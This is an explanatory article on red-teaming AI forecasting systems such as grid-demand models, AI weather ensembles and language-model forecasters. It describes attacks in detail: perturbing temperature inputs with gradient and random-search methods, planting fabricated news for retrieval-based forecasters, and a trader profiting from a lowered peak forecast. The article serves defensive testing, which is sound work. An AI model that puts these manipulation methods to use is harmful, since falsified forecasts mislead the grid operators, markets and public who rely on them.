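# Red-teaming AI forecasting systems

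## What forecasting systems are and why people attack them

An AI forecasting system takes in past data, fresh observations or news and produces a prediction, such as how much electricity a region will use tomorrow, where a storm will go, or whether a parliament will pass a bill. The system includes the data collection, the model and the prediction that somebody acts on. Red-teaming such a system means playing an adversary, with stated goals and limits, to find its weaknesses. Forecasting systems need a rather different test from the more familiar red-teaming of chatbots, in which testers try to get the model to produce harmful text.

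### Three families

Some systems predict the next values in a series of numbers, and electricity demand is the standard example. The model takes past hourly demand and "covariates", which are other quantities that help explain the series, such as temperature and the calendar. It then forecasts demand for the hours ahead. *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty* (Kaljevic, Arzola and Zhang, 2026) compared eight such models on data from New England, California and an unnamed North American utility. Four were trained only on the data set they were forecasting. The other four were foundation models, which are trained beforehand on series from many fields and can forecast a new series without further training. One of these, Chronos-2, performed best when its weather inputs were good. On the unnamed utility's data, after extra training on local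 records, its average error was 2.69% of demand without a forecast of the next day's temperature and 1.99% with a perfect one.

AI weather models predict the whole atmosphere at once. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) describes a Google DeepMind model trained on 40 years of reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather on a regular grid. Conventional forecasting approximately solves equations of atmospheric physics, whereas GenCast learned from past weather how one state of the atmosphere tends to follow another. It takes the two latest states, twelve hours apart, and refines random noise step by step into a plausible state twelve hours later. Repeating this process thirty times, each time building on the previous result, produces a 15-day forecast. Different noise produces a different forecast, so running the model fifty times gives an "ensemble" of fifty forecasts,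 and the share of them with a storm over a given city serves as the storm's probability. GenCast beat the leading conventional ensemble, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), on 97.4% of 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time. Google DeepMind's newer *WeatherNext 3* now issues forecasts every hour and supplies Search, Maps and Gemini.

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a language-model forecaster built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Several copies of a language model receive the same yes-or-no question, and each searches for news independently, using the results of one search to choose the next query. Finding articles and placing them in the model's input is called retrieval. Each copy then writes down its reasoning and a probability. A supervising model looks for disagreements among the copies, runs further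 searches to resolve them and produces a combined probability, which a statistical correction then adjusts. The designers use several copies because single runs are unstable. One run can miss a key article, while another can rely too heavily on the wrong historical base rate.

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (Forecasting Research Institute, July 2026) found several systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, who are people with unusually accurate track records. However, the human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reported that ten professionals stayed ahead of a team of the ten best bots, but by a margin well within what chance could produce.

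### One forecast from data to outcome

ISO New England, the region's grid operator, forecasts electricity demand for each hour of the current day and the next six days. The first version is due at 5:30 in the morning. The forecaster on duty combines two methods, a comparison with similar past days and a neural network.

Both depend on years of recorded weather and demand. Anyone able to alter that record could teach the network a false relation between the two. This attack is called data poisoning. Mahendran, Schmidt and Benn-Maksimovic (2026) say it looks impractical in weather forecasting, because the historical archives are well documented and tampering would be easy to notice. Their white paper, *Explainability and Adversarial Vulnerability in AI-Based Weather Forecasting Systems*, was written for a European Union programme that ECMWF helps to run.

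The live inputs are more exposed. A demand forecast needs a weather forecast, which depends on another long chain of data and processing. *From space to forecast* (Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ECMWF alone receives around 800 million observations a day and, after quality control, makes about 60 million available to its forecasting system. Most of those come from some 90 satellite instruments operated by agencies in Europe, the United States and China; others come from weather stations, aircraft, ships and buoys. A step called data assimilation combines them with a short-range forecast into one estimate of the atmosphere, and the next forecast starts from that estimate. An outsider could therefore use a false temperature forecast to shift New England's demand figure without access to the grid operator's systems.

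To change the model itself, an attacker would have to break into the operator's computers, which is ordinary hacking. Studying the model can be much easier. Developers have published most of the leading AI weather models, as Mahendran and colleagues note, so an attacker can test attacks on a private copy. Researchers have already designed an attack on GenCast this way.

Once the forecast is issued, people act on it. According to the EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency, grid operators use the day-ahead forecast to plan which power plants will run, then adjust output during the day as real demand departs from the plan. The forecast also feeds directly into the region's electricity market. Finally, somebody records the actual demand, which is less certain than it sounds because it is a calculated value. The documentation of Catalyst Cooperative, which republishes US energy data,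 defines it as metered generation minus the net flow to neighbouring grids. A faulty or falsified meter reading would make a good forecast look bad and would also enter the data used to train the next model.

Language-model forecasters are vulnerable in different places than forecasters that rely on satellite data. Their live input is whatever their searches return, and an attacker can publish an article without specialized equipment. The recorded outcome is often the ruling of a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event occurs, and that ruling may depend on a single source.

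### Measuring error

Three measures recur in the research on attacks. Mean absolute error is the average size of the miss, ignoring its direction:

- Forecasts of 100, 120 and 90 meet actual values of 110, 115 and 90.
- The misses are 10, 5 and 0, so the mean absolute error is 5.

Hong and Lee (2026), in *Reliable Grid Forecasting*, object that symmetric error measures treat underestimates and overestimates of electricity demand as equally bad, even though underestimates risk power shortages and overestimates are safer. An attacker who pushed every forecast down could therefore do more harm than the average error would suggest.

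The Brier score measures the accuracy of probability forecasts. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over questions, so lower scores are better.

- A forecaster gives 0.8 to one event and 0.3 to another, and both happen.
- The squared gaps are 0.04 and 0.49, so the score is 0.265, slightly worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by always answering 0.5.

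Good systems differ only slightly on this scale. On the benchmark that Alur and colleagues used, letting the model run its own searches improved the score from 0.1230 to 0.1140.

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies.

- A forecaster says 70% on a hundred occasions, and the event follows on about 70 of them: good calibration.
- If it follows on only 55, the forecaster is overconfident.

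Good calibration alone does not make a forecast very useful. Where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. For ensembles, Price and colleagues calculate the ratio of the spread of the runs to the size of the error. It should be close to 1, and a lower value means that the runs vary too little.

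Language models tend to err the other way. Alur and colleagues found that they hedge, giving perhaps 0.6 to an event that deserves 0.85, and the correction at the end of the pipeline pushes probabilities back towards 0 or 1. This correction can also amplify an attack, although the paper does not discuss that. Suppose it squares the odds. A forecast of 0.5 stays the same, but a forecast of 0.6 rises to about 0.69, because odds of 3 to 2 become 9 to 4. An attacker who moves the model's forecast from 0.5 to 0.6 therefore moves the published forecast by about 19 percentage points.

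All three measures are averages over many forecasts, but an attacker may care about only a single forecast. If false news raises one forecast from 0.1 to 0.9 and the event does not happen, the Brier score over a thousand questions worsens by 0.0008, which is too little for anyone to notice on a dashboard.

Even a small shift in a forecast can change a decision. Price and colleagues use a standard rule for decisions under risk: prepare whenever the probability of the event exceeds the cost of preparing divided by the loss from being unprepared. In their example, staging relief supplies before a heatwave costs a twentieth of the harm it would avert, so the threshold is 0.05. An attack that moves the forecast from 0.06 to 0.04 would therefore stop the supplies from being staged. If no heatwave comes, the attack will have improved the Brier score. To judge whether an attack matters, a red team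 has to check its effect on the decision as well as on the forecast error.

### Red-teaming and its neighbours

Operators already test their forecasts in several ways, and it is easy to take one of these for a red-team exercise.

Back-testing runs a system on past questions with known answers, while hiding everything that appeared after the supposed date of the forecast. Later information is hard to hide completely. A harmless-looking search for analysis of a company's share price can return an article that gives the answer, and Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of their search results leaked later information in some form. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of published claims on the Effective Altruism Forum, therefore does not treat back-tests as proof that any bot equals a superforecaster. Even a back-test without leaks only replays the data and news of the time, so if nobody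 was trying to fool the system then, the test shows little about how the system would perform under attack.

An accuracy benchmark ranks many systems by their answers to the same questions. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) compares evaluation to rerunning existing software tests, and red-teaming to finding new bugs and writing tests for them.

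The closest thing is an ordinary stress test by Kaljevic and colleagues, who added random noise to the temperature forecasts that their models received. When the noise was about as large as the typical error of a simple statistical temperature model, Chronos-2's error on the unnamed utility's data rose from 1.99% to 2.58%. When the noise was five times as large, the error reached 5.62%, about twice the error with no temperature forecast.

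But that noise was random, independent from hour to hour, and zero on average, so a system that tolerates it can still fail against an adversary. Independent errors largely cancel. If each of 24 hourly temperatures is off by a typical 1 degree, the day's average is off by only about 0.2. An adversary able to change each temperature by 1 degree would push all 24 the same way and move the average by the full degree, or would find the few hours to which the model is most sensitive.

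*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces red-teaming to the Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. The RAND Corporation kept the colours when it ran Cold War simulations for the US government, with red as the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency used red teams to test the security of classified computer systems, and private firms later hired "tiger teams" for similar jobs. AI developers adopted the practice from computer security, but Majumdar and colleagues think they narrowed it by testing the model and neglecting the system and the people around it. This criticism applies well to forecasting, since most of the openings for attack in the New England example lie outside the model.

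### Why a forecast is an unusual target

Testers cannot tell from a single forecast whether their attack on a forecasting system worked, as they can when a chatbot prints instructions for a weapon. Nobody knows the right answer on the day the system gives an event a 70% chance. The outcome will not show whether the forecast was sound either, because an event with a 70% chance fails to happen three times in ten. Testers therefore have to compare the system's answers to the same question with and without their interference.

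The attacker of a chatbot is also often its user, whereas people who use a forecasting system usually want accurate forecasts. The danger comes from third parties who supply the system's inputs or can influence someone who does. No forecasting centre controls all the instruments it relies on, let alone the world's news sites.

Some people may gain from a wrong forecast, and the most obvious motive is money. Weather forecasts move prices in energy, agriculture and commodities, and Mahendran and colleagues add that they affect insurance costs and the value of property in places that may flood. A trader who knows in advance which way a widely used forecast will be wrong can bet against it. This is more direct in prediction markets, where people trade on the forecast itself. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting a start-up founder who said his AI had turned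 $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, one of these markets. When software trades on its own forecasts, an attacker can make money by misleading it.

An attacker may also sabotage a forecast without seeking profit. A hostile state might want a storm to arrive without warning, and Mahendran and colleagues think a state could conceivably manipulate its own weather satellites to mislead others. The last motive they name is political influence, chiefly through climate projections, which affect public opinion. A published probability that a candidate will win an election is an obvious target for the same reason.

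It is hard to say how often anyone acts on these motives. Mahendran and colleagues know of no attack on an operational AI weather model and expect that one would take considerable skill and effort. This offers limited reassurance because AI weather models have been in operation for only a few years, and forecasts are wrong often enough without interference that a small error caused by an attack could be mistaken for an ordinary one.

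## Designing a red-team exercise for a forecaster

Before it touches any data, a red team needs to write a plan that covers the decision at risk, the attacker, the limits of the test and what result would count as a successful attack. For example, the attacker might be a trader who wants a utility's forecast of tomorrow's electricity demand to be too low.

### The decision to protect

The utility buys most of its power a day ahead, based on its demand forecast. If demand turns out higher, it buys the rest on the day, when a shortage may have raised the price. A trader who knows the shortage is coming can buy power a day ahead and sell it on the day. Suppose a megawatt-hour for the evening peak costs $50 the day before and $80 on the day. A trader who bought 100 megawatt-hours makes $3,000, and the utility pays $30 extra for every megawatt-hour it failed to buy in advance. *Design of Load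 Forecast Systems Resilient Against Cyber-Attacks* (Barreto and Koutsoukos, 2019) analyses a similar case, in which a power generator alters sensor readings to profit from a wrong forecast.

Microsoft's AI red team also advises testers to decide first what harm could follow and then work backwards to the ways an attacker could cause it (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*). A team that starts from a favourite technique can easily spend weeks producing errors that nobody would act on. The trader gains little from a low forecast for three in the morning, when power is plentiful. He needs an error at the evening peak that is large enough to leave the utility short. We assume this takes an error of 3%, or 30 megawatts on a peak of 1,000.

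Majumdar and colleagues would also have the utility list what the system must never do, because this often reveals hidden assumptions. For example, the utility might decide that the forecast must never miss a cold evening's peak by 5% without setting off an alarm.

### The threat model

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, what they can change and what they know. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) defines each part precisely for models that forecast series of numbers.

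An untargeted attack aims to make the forecast as wrong as possible in any direction, while a targeted attack steers it towards a chosen series. Zhang and colleagues build that series by multiplying every value of the clean forecast by a number *a* and adding an amount *c* that can differ from hour to hour. With *a* = 0.97 and *c* = 0, the whole forecast drops by 3%. With *a* = 1 and *c* = −30 megawatts between five and eight in the evening, only the peak drops. The trader wants this drop in the peak, and an untargeted attack might instead push the forecast up and lose the trader money.

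A perturbation budget sets two limits on what the attacker can change. In a series of *L* values, the attacker may change at most a share *r* of them, and none by more than *ε*. If the model reads 48 hourly temperatures, *r* is 0.25 and *ε* is 2 degrees, the attacker may change 12 temperatures by up to 2 degrees each. Without the first limit, the attacker could shift the entire series, and without the second, they could enter a temperature of 60 degrees. Zhang and colleagues tie *ε* to the variance of each series, which helps when comparing models across many data sets. A utility can choose more realistic limits because it knows which of its feeds an outsider could reach and how large an error its checks would miss.

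An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, with full access to the model's parameters, to black-box, without access to its internals. Even the black-box attacker of Zhang and colleagues can send the model inputs and see its forecasts, which the trader probably cannot do. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026), a study of language-model forecasters, assumes a much weaker attacker, who knows the question and publishes an article but never sees the system's searches or its answer.

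A red-team exercise can easily assume that attackers know more about the forecaster than they would in practice. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, criticises research on attacks that need unimpeded access to a model, since ordinary security makes such access unlikely, but adds that an attack developed on an accessible model may still work on a protected one. Attacks on demand forecasters may not need to be developed on another model first. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2019) designed false inputs for these forecasters with a black-box method, and *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* (2019) describes steering forecasts by falsifying only the temperatures from online weather services.

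The trader's plan can now become a claim that a test could refute:

- A trader who can alter 12 of 48 hourly temperatures by up to 2 degrees, and who cannot query the model, can lower the evening-peak forecast by at least 3% on at least one day in five.

Unlike the trader, a red team working for the utility has full access to the model, so it can start by searching for the most damaging change within the budget. If a thorough search finds nothing that lowers the peak by 3%, a trader with less knowledge is unlikely to do better, and the team can move on to another scenario.

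### Scenarios

A scenario also specifies how the trader gets control of the temperature data. The National Academies recommend studying two kinds of attacker, one who manipulates what a computer system observes without breaking into it, and one who breaks in first. The trader could send false readings to a weather service that accepts data from private stations, or could intercept the data on its way into the utility's computers. The first route tests whether the utility compares its data sources, and the second tests how well it protects its network.

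Bullwinkel and colleagues also play the role of people who cause a failure by accident. Direct sunlight on a thermometer could raise the recorded temperature just as the trader would, so the exercise is useful to the utility even if no trader ever tries this.

Microsoft's team describes each attack in a standard form. In a slightly shortened version, the trader's looks like this:

| Part | The trader scenario |
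|---|---|
| System | The utility's demand forecast, from the temperature feed to the purchase of power |
| Actor | A trader without access to the utility's computers |
| Procedure | On a winter day, raise up to 12 hourly temperatures by up to 2 degrees |
| Weakness | The utility uses one weather service and does not compare it with another |
| Impact | The utility buys at least 30 megawatts too little for the evening peak |

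On a winter evening the trader raises the temperatures, because warmer air means less heating, but on a hot summer evening they would lower them, because cooler air means less air conditioning.

### Testing more than the model

By October 2024 Microsoft's team had run over 80 exercises on more than 100 products, most of them involving generative AI. Its best-known lesson is that attackers don't have to compute gradients. A gradient shows how the model's output would respond to a tiny change in each input, and computing one typically requires full access to the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple tricks often work as well as gradient-based attacks, or better. They cite a study of 100 web pages that had got past a phishing detector. The attackers had mostly cropped images, masked parts of them or stretched logos. A phishing detector is a predictive model, so the lesson applies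 beyond chatbots.

For the utility, the lesson is to try crude failures first, such as a feed that stops, a sensor stuck at one value, or yesterday's temperatures sent again. Gradient attacks are still useful because they can find small changes that pass checks that would catch crude ones.

The lesson that red-teaming is not benchmarking also carries over fully, since a benchmark made of past demand data contains no trader. Once a red team has found an attack, the utility can add it to its routine tests. But the team's success rate doesn't measure how often the forecaster fails in daily use. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) assigns that task to field testing, which observes a system in regular use.

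Other lessons carry over less well. Bullwinkel and colleagues stress that offensive or biased content is hard to measure because people disagree about it, but anyone can calculate a forecast error in megawatts. A model that takes only numbers as input also has no safety instructions for an attacker to override. Language-model forecasters, however, read text, so the Microsoft team's warning about malicious instructions hidden in retrieved documents applies to them directly.

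Majumdar and colleagues extend red-teaming to the organisation around the model by dividing the life of an AI system into seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. Working through these stages could reveal weaknesses that a test of the model alone would miss. At the data stage, a red team would ask who supplies the utility's temperature data. At deployment, it would cut off that feed and see what the system falls back on. At maintenance, it would check whether staff receive so many false alarms that they ignore the real ones.

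This is an argument rather than an experimental result, and Majumdar and colleagues concede that methods from computer security may not transfer fully to AI. Their programme is also too large for one exercise. A utility can narrow it by tracing one decision back through the system. For the trader, that path includes the weather service, the data link, the model, the forecaster on duty and the person who buys the power. The red team should find out whether the forecaster would notice an unusual figure and has the authority to change it.

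### Rules, limits and team

The red team should work on a copy of the forecaster, because a false forecast in the live system could leave the utility short of power. Zhang and Stadie put their invented articles into a frozen news archive rather than on the open web, where other forecasting systems and people might have believed them. They had to rebuild two commercial forecasters from published descriptions, so their results apply only indirectly to the companies' own systems. An operator can get more direct results by copying the system it runs.

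The rules should also name someone who can halt the exercise at any time and state whether the forecaster on duty will be told about it. Telling them is safer, but then the exercise cannot show whether they would have noticed the attack. Red-team members must not trade on what they learn, since they will know how to move the forecast.

Majumdar and colleagues recommend a team from several professions. The trader scenario needs a demand forecaster who can tell a plausible temperature from an absurd one, a machine-learning engineer, a security tester, and someone from the trading desk who can say whether the attack would make money. The people who built the model should explain it to the team but should not decide whether an attack succeeded.

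Software can repeat an attack hundreds of times, which helps the team estimate how often the attack works. Bullwinkel and colleagues have people choose which risks to test, and they found language models unreliable as judges in specialised fields. Their red team only looks for weaknesses, and the product's developers fix them. Majumdar and colleagues would add a defending "blue team" to work alongside the red team.

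### Measuring the effect

Every attacked forecast needs a clean forecast to compare it with, made for the same day by the same model from the same data, apart from the attacker's change. If the team compared Tuesday's attacked forecast with Monday's clean one, it could not tell how much of the difference came from the attack and how much from the change in weather.

Zhang and colleagues measure a targeted attack on a numerical forecast by the share of the distance to the target that the forecast covers. If the clean forecast is 1,000 megawatts, the target 970 and the attacked forecast 979, the attack has covered 21 of 30 megawatts, or 70%. The share can be high even when the forecast moves little, if the target is close to the clean forecast, so they also report the plain error. The utility should count the days on which the forecast falls by the full 30 megawatts, because an attack that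 covers 70% of the distance still misses the trader's threshold.

The trader succeeds only if the false temperatures reach the model and the model responds to them. Zhang and Stadie measured these steps separately, first by giving the model their article directly, and then by leaving the system to find it. If the trader's temperatures get past the utility's checks on half of all days, and lower the forecast enough on 40% of those, the attack works on one day in five. The utility can use the separate figures to decide whether to improve its checks or its model.

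The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the flip rate. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) calculate it as the share of "eligible" forecasts that cross 0.5, where eligible forecasts are those that start on the opposite side from the one the attacker wants. Some forecasts cross even without an attack, because language models give slightly different answers each time, and 0.48 can become 0.52. Lu and Zhang therefore measured each forecaster's noise floor, the share of forecasts that flipped between two runs without an attack. For one forecaster, it was 12%.

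The noise floor depends on the kind of system. It is zero for a demand model that always gives the same output for the same input, but above zero for an ensemble weather model that starts from fresh random noise, unless the team uses the same random numbers in the clean and attacked runs.

Any new information can move a forecast, so the exercise also needs a placebo. Lu and Zhang wrote balanced articles on the topic of each question and gave the forecaster five of them. On one system these flipped 30% of eligible forecasts upwards and 17% downwards, because the model tended to raise its probability whenever it found more articles. This bias helped attackers pushing towards "yes". Zhang and Stadie used genuine news articles as their control, which is a slightly different test because real news can be a good reason to change a forecast. (They use "placebo" to mean a clean re-run, which Lu and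 Zhang use to measure the noise floor.) In the trader scenario, a suitable placebo changes the same number of temperatures by the same amount, but in random directions.

Suppose a red team has 50 eligible forecasts and gets these results:

| Run | Forecasts that flip | Share of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 30 | 60% |
| Placebo | 12 | 24% |
| Clean re-run | 6 | 12% |

The attack's net effect over the placebo is 30 − 12 = 18 forecasts, or 36 percentage points. The raw 60% overstates the effect of the false content because it includes flips that a harmless article would also have caused. About half of the placebo's flips are probably ordinary variation, since 6 forecasts flipped when nothing had changed. Subtracting those 6 as well would count that variation twice, because the placebo run already includes it.

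Raw rates can even rank two systems in the wrong order. If a second system flips 50% of the time under attack but only 4% under the placebo, its net figure is 46 points. It is more vulnerable to false content than the first system, although its raw rate is lower.

Fifty forecasts is also a rather small sample. If the attack and placebo results were independent samples, the margin of error would be about 18 points, so the true net effect could be from 18 to 54 points. Running each question five times would not produce 250 independent results, because all the runs on a question share the same article and the same news. Zhang and Stadie allow for this by calculating their margins of error from whole questions rather than individual runs.

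A flip rate ignores the size of the change. A move from 0.49 to 0.51 counts as a success, but a move from 0.10 to 0.45 counts as a failure. The team should also report the average shift and check whether forecasts cross the probability at which someone would act on them, which may be far from 0.5.

### Fixing the rules in advance

A team that chooses its measure after seeing the results is likely to find an apparent success even if no attack works. If it tries 20 useless attacks, each with a 5% chance of looking effective by luck, the chance that at least one looks effective is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Choosing the best hour of the day or the threshold with the strongest result afterwards also makes a false success more likely. Zhang and Stadie fixed their questions, the direction of each attack and their measures before the relevant runs. They also checked that their conclusions held when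 they halved or doubled the thresholds.

Red-teaming can remain an open-ended search if the team works in two phases. In the first, the team experiments freely on one set of days or questions, then writes down its best attack and what would count as success. In the second, it runs that attack on a set it has not used. The team reports only the second result as a success rate.

### Keeping later information out

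Red teams usually rely on back-tests, because waiting for new questions to resolve can take months. If later information leaks into a back-test, it can hide a weakness. A system with access to the outcome may be unaffected by a false article that would have misled it at the time, and so appear more robust than it is.

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, examined published tests and found three kinds of leak. The first comes from the choice of questions. Suppose a tester in 2025 gives a model a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model that knows the question has already been settled can infer that the answer is no. At least 3.8% of the questions in one data set, and at least 10% in another, allowed such shortcuts. To prevent them, Paleka and colleagues recommend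 using only questions for which the tester could by now have confirmed any of the possible answers. Questions that researchers write afterwards from news reports have a related flaw. On one such set, even weak classifiers got more than 80% of the yes-or-no answers right, and Paleka and colleagues judged over 90% of the questions too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand. One question was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit.

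Search engines are the second source of leaks. Publishers update pages without changing the date, and sidebars show current headlines. A search restricted to January–September 2024 returned a page that mentioned a Nobel Prize announced that October. Ranking can also leak information. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 prominently showed the city's virology institute, which became famous only with the pandemic. Filters catch the obvious cases, but an archive with reliable dates is safer. Lu and Zhang built one from 17.4 million articles and dated each article by when a crawler collected it, because the articles' own dates ran from 1995 to 2029. To avoid biased ranking, Paleka and colleagues suggest simple keyword search or older search models, though these may find fewer of the relevant articles.

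The third source is the model's own memory. Developers publish a "knowledge cutoff" as guidance for users, but the training data may include later events. GPT-4o first responded that it had no knowledge of a November 2023 meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi, which took place after its stated cutoff. When the testers told it that its cutoff was a month later, it gave the correct date. Paleka and colleagues admit that this could have been a good guess, since the press was already discussing a visit. They recommend testing only on events after the model's release, or at least a few months after its stated cutoff.

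The GPT-4o case also weakens the common check of asking a model what it knows about particular events. Zhang and Stadie asked each of their models about 20 events from 2026, and every answer was "unknown". This is some evidence that the models had no knowledge of those events, but a different prompt can bring out knowledge from a model that has answered "unknown".

Numerical forecasters have a version of the same problem, because agencies and companies revise their figures and many databases keep only the latest version. Paleka and colleagues give the example of Enron, which in 2002 drastically changed its reported earnings for 1998–2001. The utility should test its model on the demand figures and temperature forecasts it had on the day of each forecast. Using measured temperatures instead would give the model information nobody had at the time, and would leave out the forecast feed that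 the trader wants to falsify.

### When to stop

Some events should end an exercise at once, such as test data reaching the live system or signs of a real intruder. The plan should also set the number of test days and hours of work in advance, so that the team does not continue until an attack succeeds.

A forecaster may still be vulnerable even if the red team finds no successful attack. If an attack fails on all 50 test days, its true success rate could still be as high as about 6%, and the result covers only the attacks the team tried. The National Academies warn that defences designed for known attacks do not work against new ones.

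Bullwinkel and colleagues say that securing an AI system never ends, and suggest the more practical aim of making an attack cost more than it would earn. The utility can use this aim to decide when to stop testing a scenario. If the trader can make $3,000 an hour on a few evenings a year, and the cheapest attack that still works requires control of three independent weather services, the team can move on to another scenario. It should return to this one when the stakes, the model or the data feeds change.

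### Exercises by operators

Few operators seem to have published a red-team exercise on their own forecasters. The closest example comes from a US government laboratory, where Wallace, Liao and colleagues (2024, *CloudZero Phase 2 Technical Report*) simulated part of the electricity network of Austin, Texas, including the loads of about 78,000 customers, and sent the data to a demand forecaster on Amazon's cloud. They then played an attacker who had gained access to a poorly maintained private network connection. A script intercepted the power readings on their way to the cloud and replaced them with zeros, which made the forecast useless.

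The attack needed no gradients or knowledge of the model, and the cloud services worked as designed. Wallace and colleagues note that a simple check for implausible values would have prevented the attack. They add that an attacker could instead alter the readings slightly to produce a wrong forecast, which might cause automatic systems to cut off customers, but they did not test this. Testing it would be more interesting, because a range check that rejects zeros may well accept a reading that is 3% too low.

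Other public work provides tools or advice. *Online Testbed for Evaluating Vulnerability of Deep Learning Based Power Grid Load Forecasters*, by Neema, Volgyesi and colleagues, presents a simulator for attacking models that forecast electricity demand. Mahendran and colleagues recommend red-teaming for AI weather models. GridEx, a security exercise held by the electricity industry, had more than 250 participants, according to the teiss article *North American grid regulator tests physical cyber security preparedness*. It tests the readiness of the whole sector and is not designed around forecasting models.

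Grid operators, weather services, banks and armed forces all have reason to keep such results private, so they may run these exercises and not publish them. Because published results are lacking, outsiders have to judge the danger mostly from attacks on copies.

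## Changing the numbers a model reads

The most direct attack on a numerical forecaster is to change a few of its input numbers. Two models that look equally good in ordinary tests can differ a great deal in how far their forecasts then move.

### Two models that agree

Suppose two models forecast the next hour's electricity demand from the last three readings. The averaging model multiplies the latest reading by 0.7, the one before it by 0.2 and the oldest by 0.1, then adds up the results. The trend model does the same with 1.6, −0.8 and 0.2. If all three readings are 100, both models forecast 100.

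An attacker may now change each reading by up to 2. To push the forecast up, they raise the readings with a positive weight and lower any with a negative weight:

| Model | Readings after the attack, latest first | Attacked forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 102, 102, 102 | 102 |
| Trend | 102, 98, 102 | 105.2 |

The largest possible shift is the permitted change times the sum of the weights' absolute values. That is 2 × 1 = 2 for the averaging model and 2 × 2.6 = 5.2 for the trend model.

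Accuracy tests can miss this difference and even favour the more fragile model. Suppose hourly demand is 96, 98, 100 and then 102. For the last hour, the averaging model forecasts 99.2 and the trend model 100.8, so a utility that chose by accuracy would pick the trend model, which is easier to attack. Adding random noise would expose some of the difference but understate the danger, because random errors partly cancel.

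### Finding the most damaging change

An attacker can use a linear model's weights to decide which way to change each reading. In a neural network, the effect of one reading depends on all the others, so the attacker uses the gradient instead. The quickest method changes every reading by the full permitted amount in the direction given by the gradient. This finds the best attack within the limit on a linear model, but it may not on a network, because a network's gradient can change as the readings change.

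Projected gradient descent therefore takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

δₖ₊₁ = Π( δₖ + α · sign(∇g(δₖ)) )

- δₖ is the list of changes to the readings after *k* steps.
- *g* is the attacker's score. In an untargeted attack it is the distance between the attacked and clean forecasts, and in a targeted attack it is the distance from the target with a minus sign.
- ∇*g* is the gradient of that score. "Sign" keeps only its direction for each reading, up or down, and α is the size of the step.
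- Π, the projection, brings the changes back within the perturbation budget. If a step leaves a temperature 2.3 degrees too high and the limit is 2, the projection sets it to 2.

An untargeted attack needs to start with a small random change to the readings. Without it, the attacked and clean forecasts are identical, so the gradient gives no direction. When an attack could change only some readings, Zhang and colleagues altered the latest ones, which usually affect the forecast most. They ran each attack for 300 steps.

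This search can get stuck and miss the worst change. For piecewise-linear networks, *Availability Adversarial Attack and Countermeasures for Deep Learning-based Load Forecasting* (2023) describes an exact optimisation method for finding the best attack within the budget. Exact methods tend to be slow on large networks, but a red team needs a method of this kind before it can claim that no attack within a given budget works.

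An attacker who sees only the forecasts can estimate the gradient by nudging one reading at a time slightly up, then slightly down, and comparing the forecasts. With 128 readings, a full estimate takes 256 forecasts. Zhang and colleagues allowed this method 500 forecasts, which may be why it was the weakest they tried. A random search did better. It adds a small random pattern to the input and keeps it if the attack improves. Otherwise it tries subtracting the pattern before moving on to another. Patterns confined to a short stretch of time worked better than smooth waves or changes to single readings.

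Someone who cannot query the model can train a substitute on similar data, find changes to the input numbers that distort the substitute's forecasts, and hope that the same changes work on the real model.

### Six foundation models

Zhang and colleagues attacked six foundation models on eight data sets, which ranged from Seattle road traffic and solar power to retail sales and US births. Each model received 128 past values of a series and had no extra training on these data. The main measure was the relative error deviation (RED), which for an untargeted attack is

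RED = (error under attack − clean error) / clean error

with a tiny constant added to the denominator to avoid division by zero. A value of 0 means that the attack had no effect, and 1 means that it doubled the error. The lowest and highest values across the eight data sets were:

| Model | White-box attack | Black-box random search |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 14.59 to 48.79 | 0.96 to 3.99 |
| Moirai | 0.31 to 1.63 | 0.06 to 0.72 |
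| UniTS | 0.06 to 1.46 | −0.01 to 0.23 |
| TimeMoE | 0.04 to 0.81 | 0.37 to 1.60 |
| TabPFN-TS | – | 0.52 to 2.50 |
| Chronos | – | 0.05 to 1.11 |

TimesFM, a Google model, did by far the worst under white-box attack. On the electricity data its RED score was 27.25, while UniTS scored 0.18. RED can exaggerate such a result, because a model with a very small clean error gets a high score even if its attacked forecasts remain usable. That does not explain this gap, because the two models' clean errors were almost equal, at 27% of the average value for TimesFM and 28% for UniTS.

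TimeMoE's low white-box scores are weak evidence that it is robust. On all eight data sets, the random search did more damage than the gradient attack, and an attacker with full access could have used the random search too. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the model's internal switching between sub-networks disrupts the gradient. If so, the gradient attack failed for a technical reason, and the model is less robust than its white-box scores suggest. Chronos and TabPFN-TS have no white-box scores because they sort their inputs into discrete bins, which rules out an ordinary gradient attack. Zhang and colleagues attribute UniTS's resistance to its training on several tasks at once, but they did not test this explanation.

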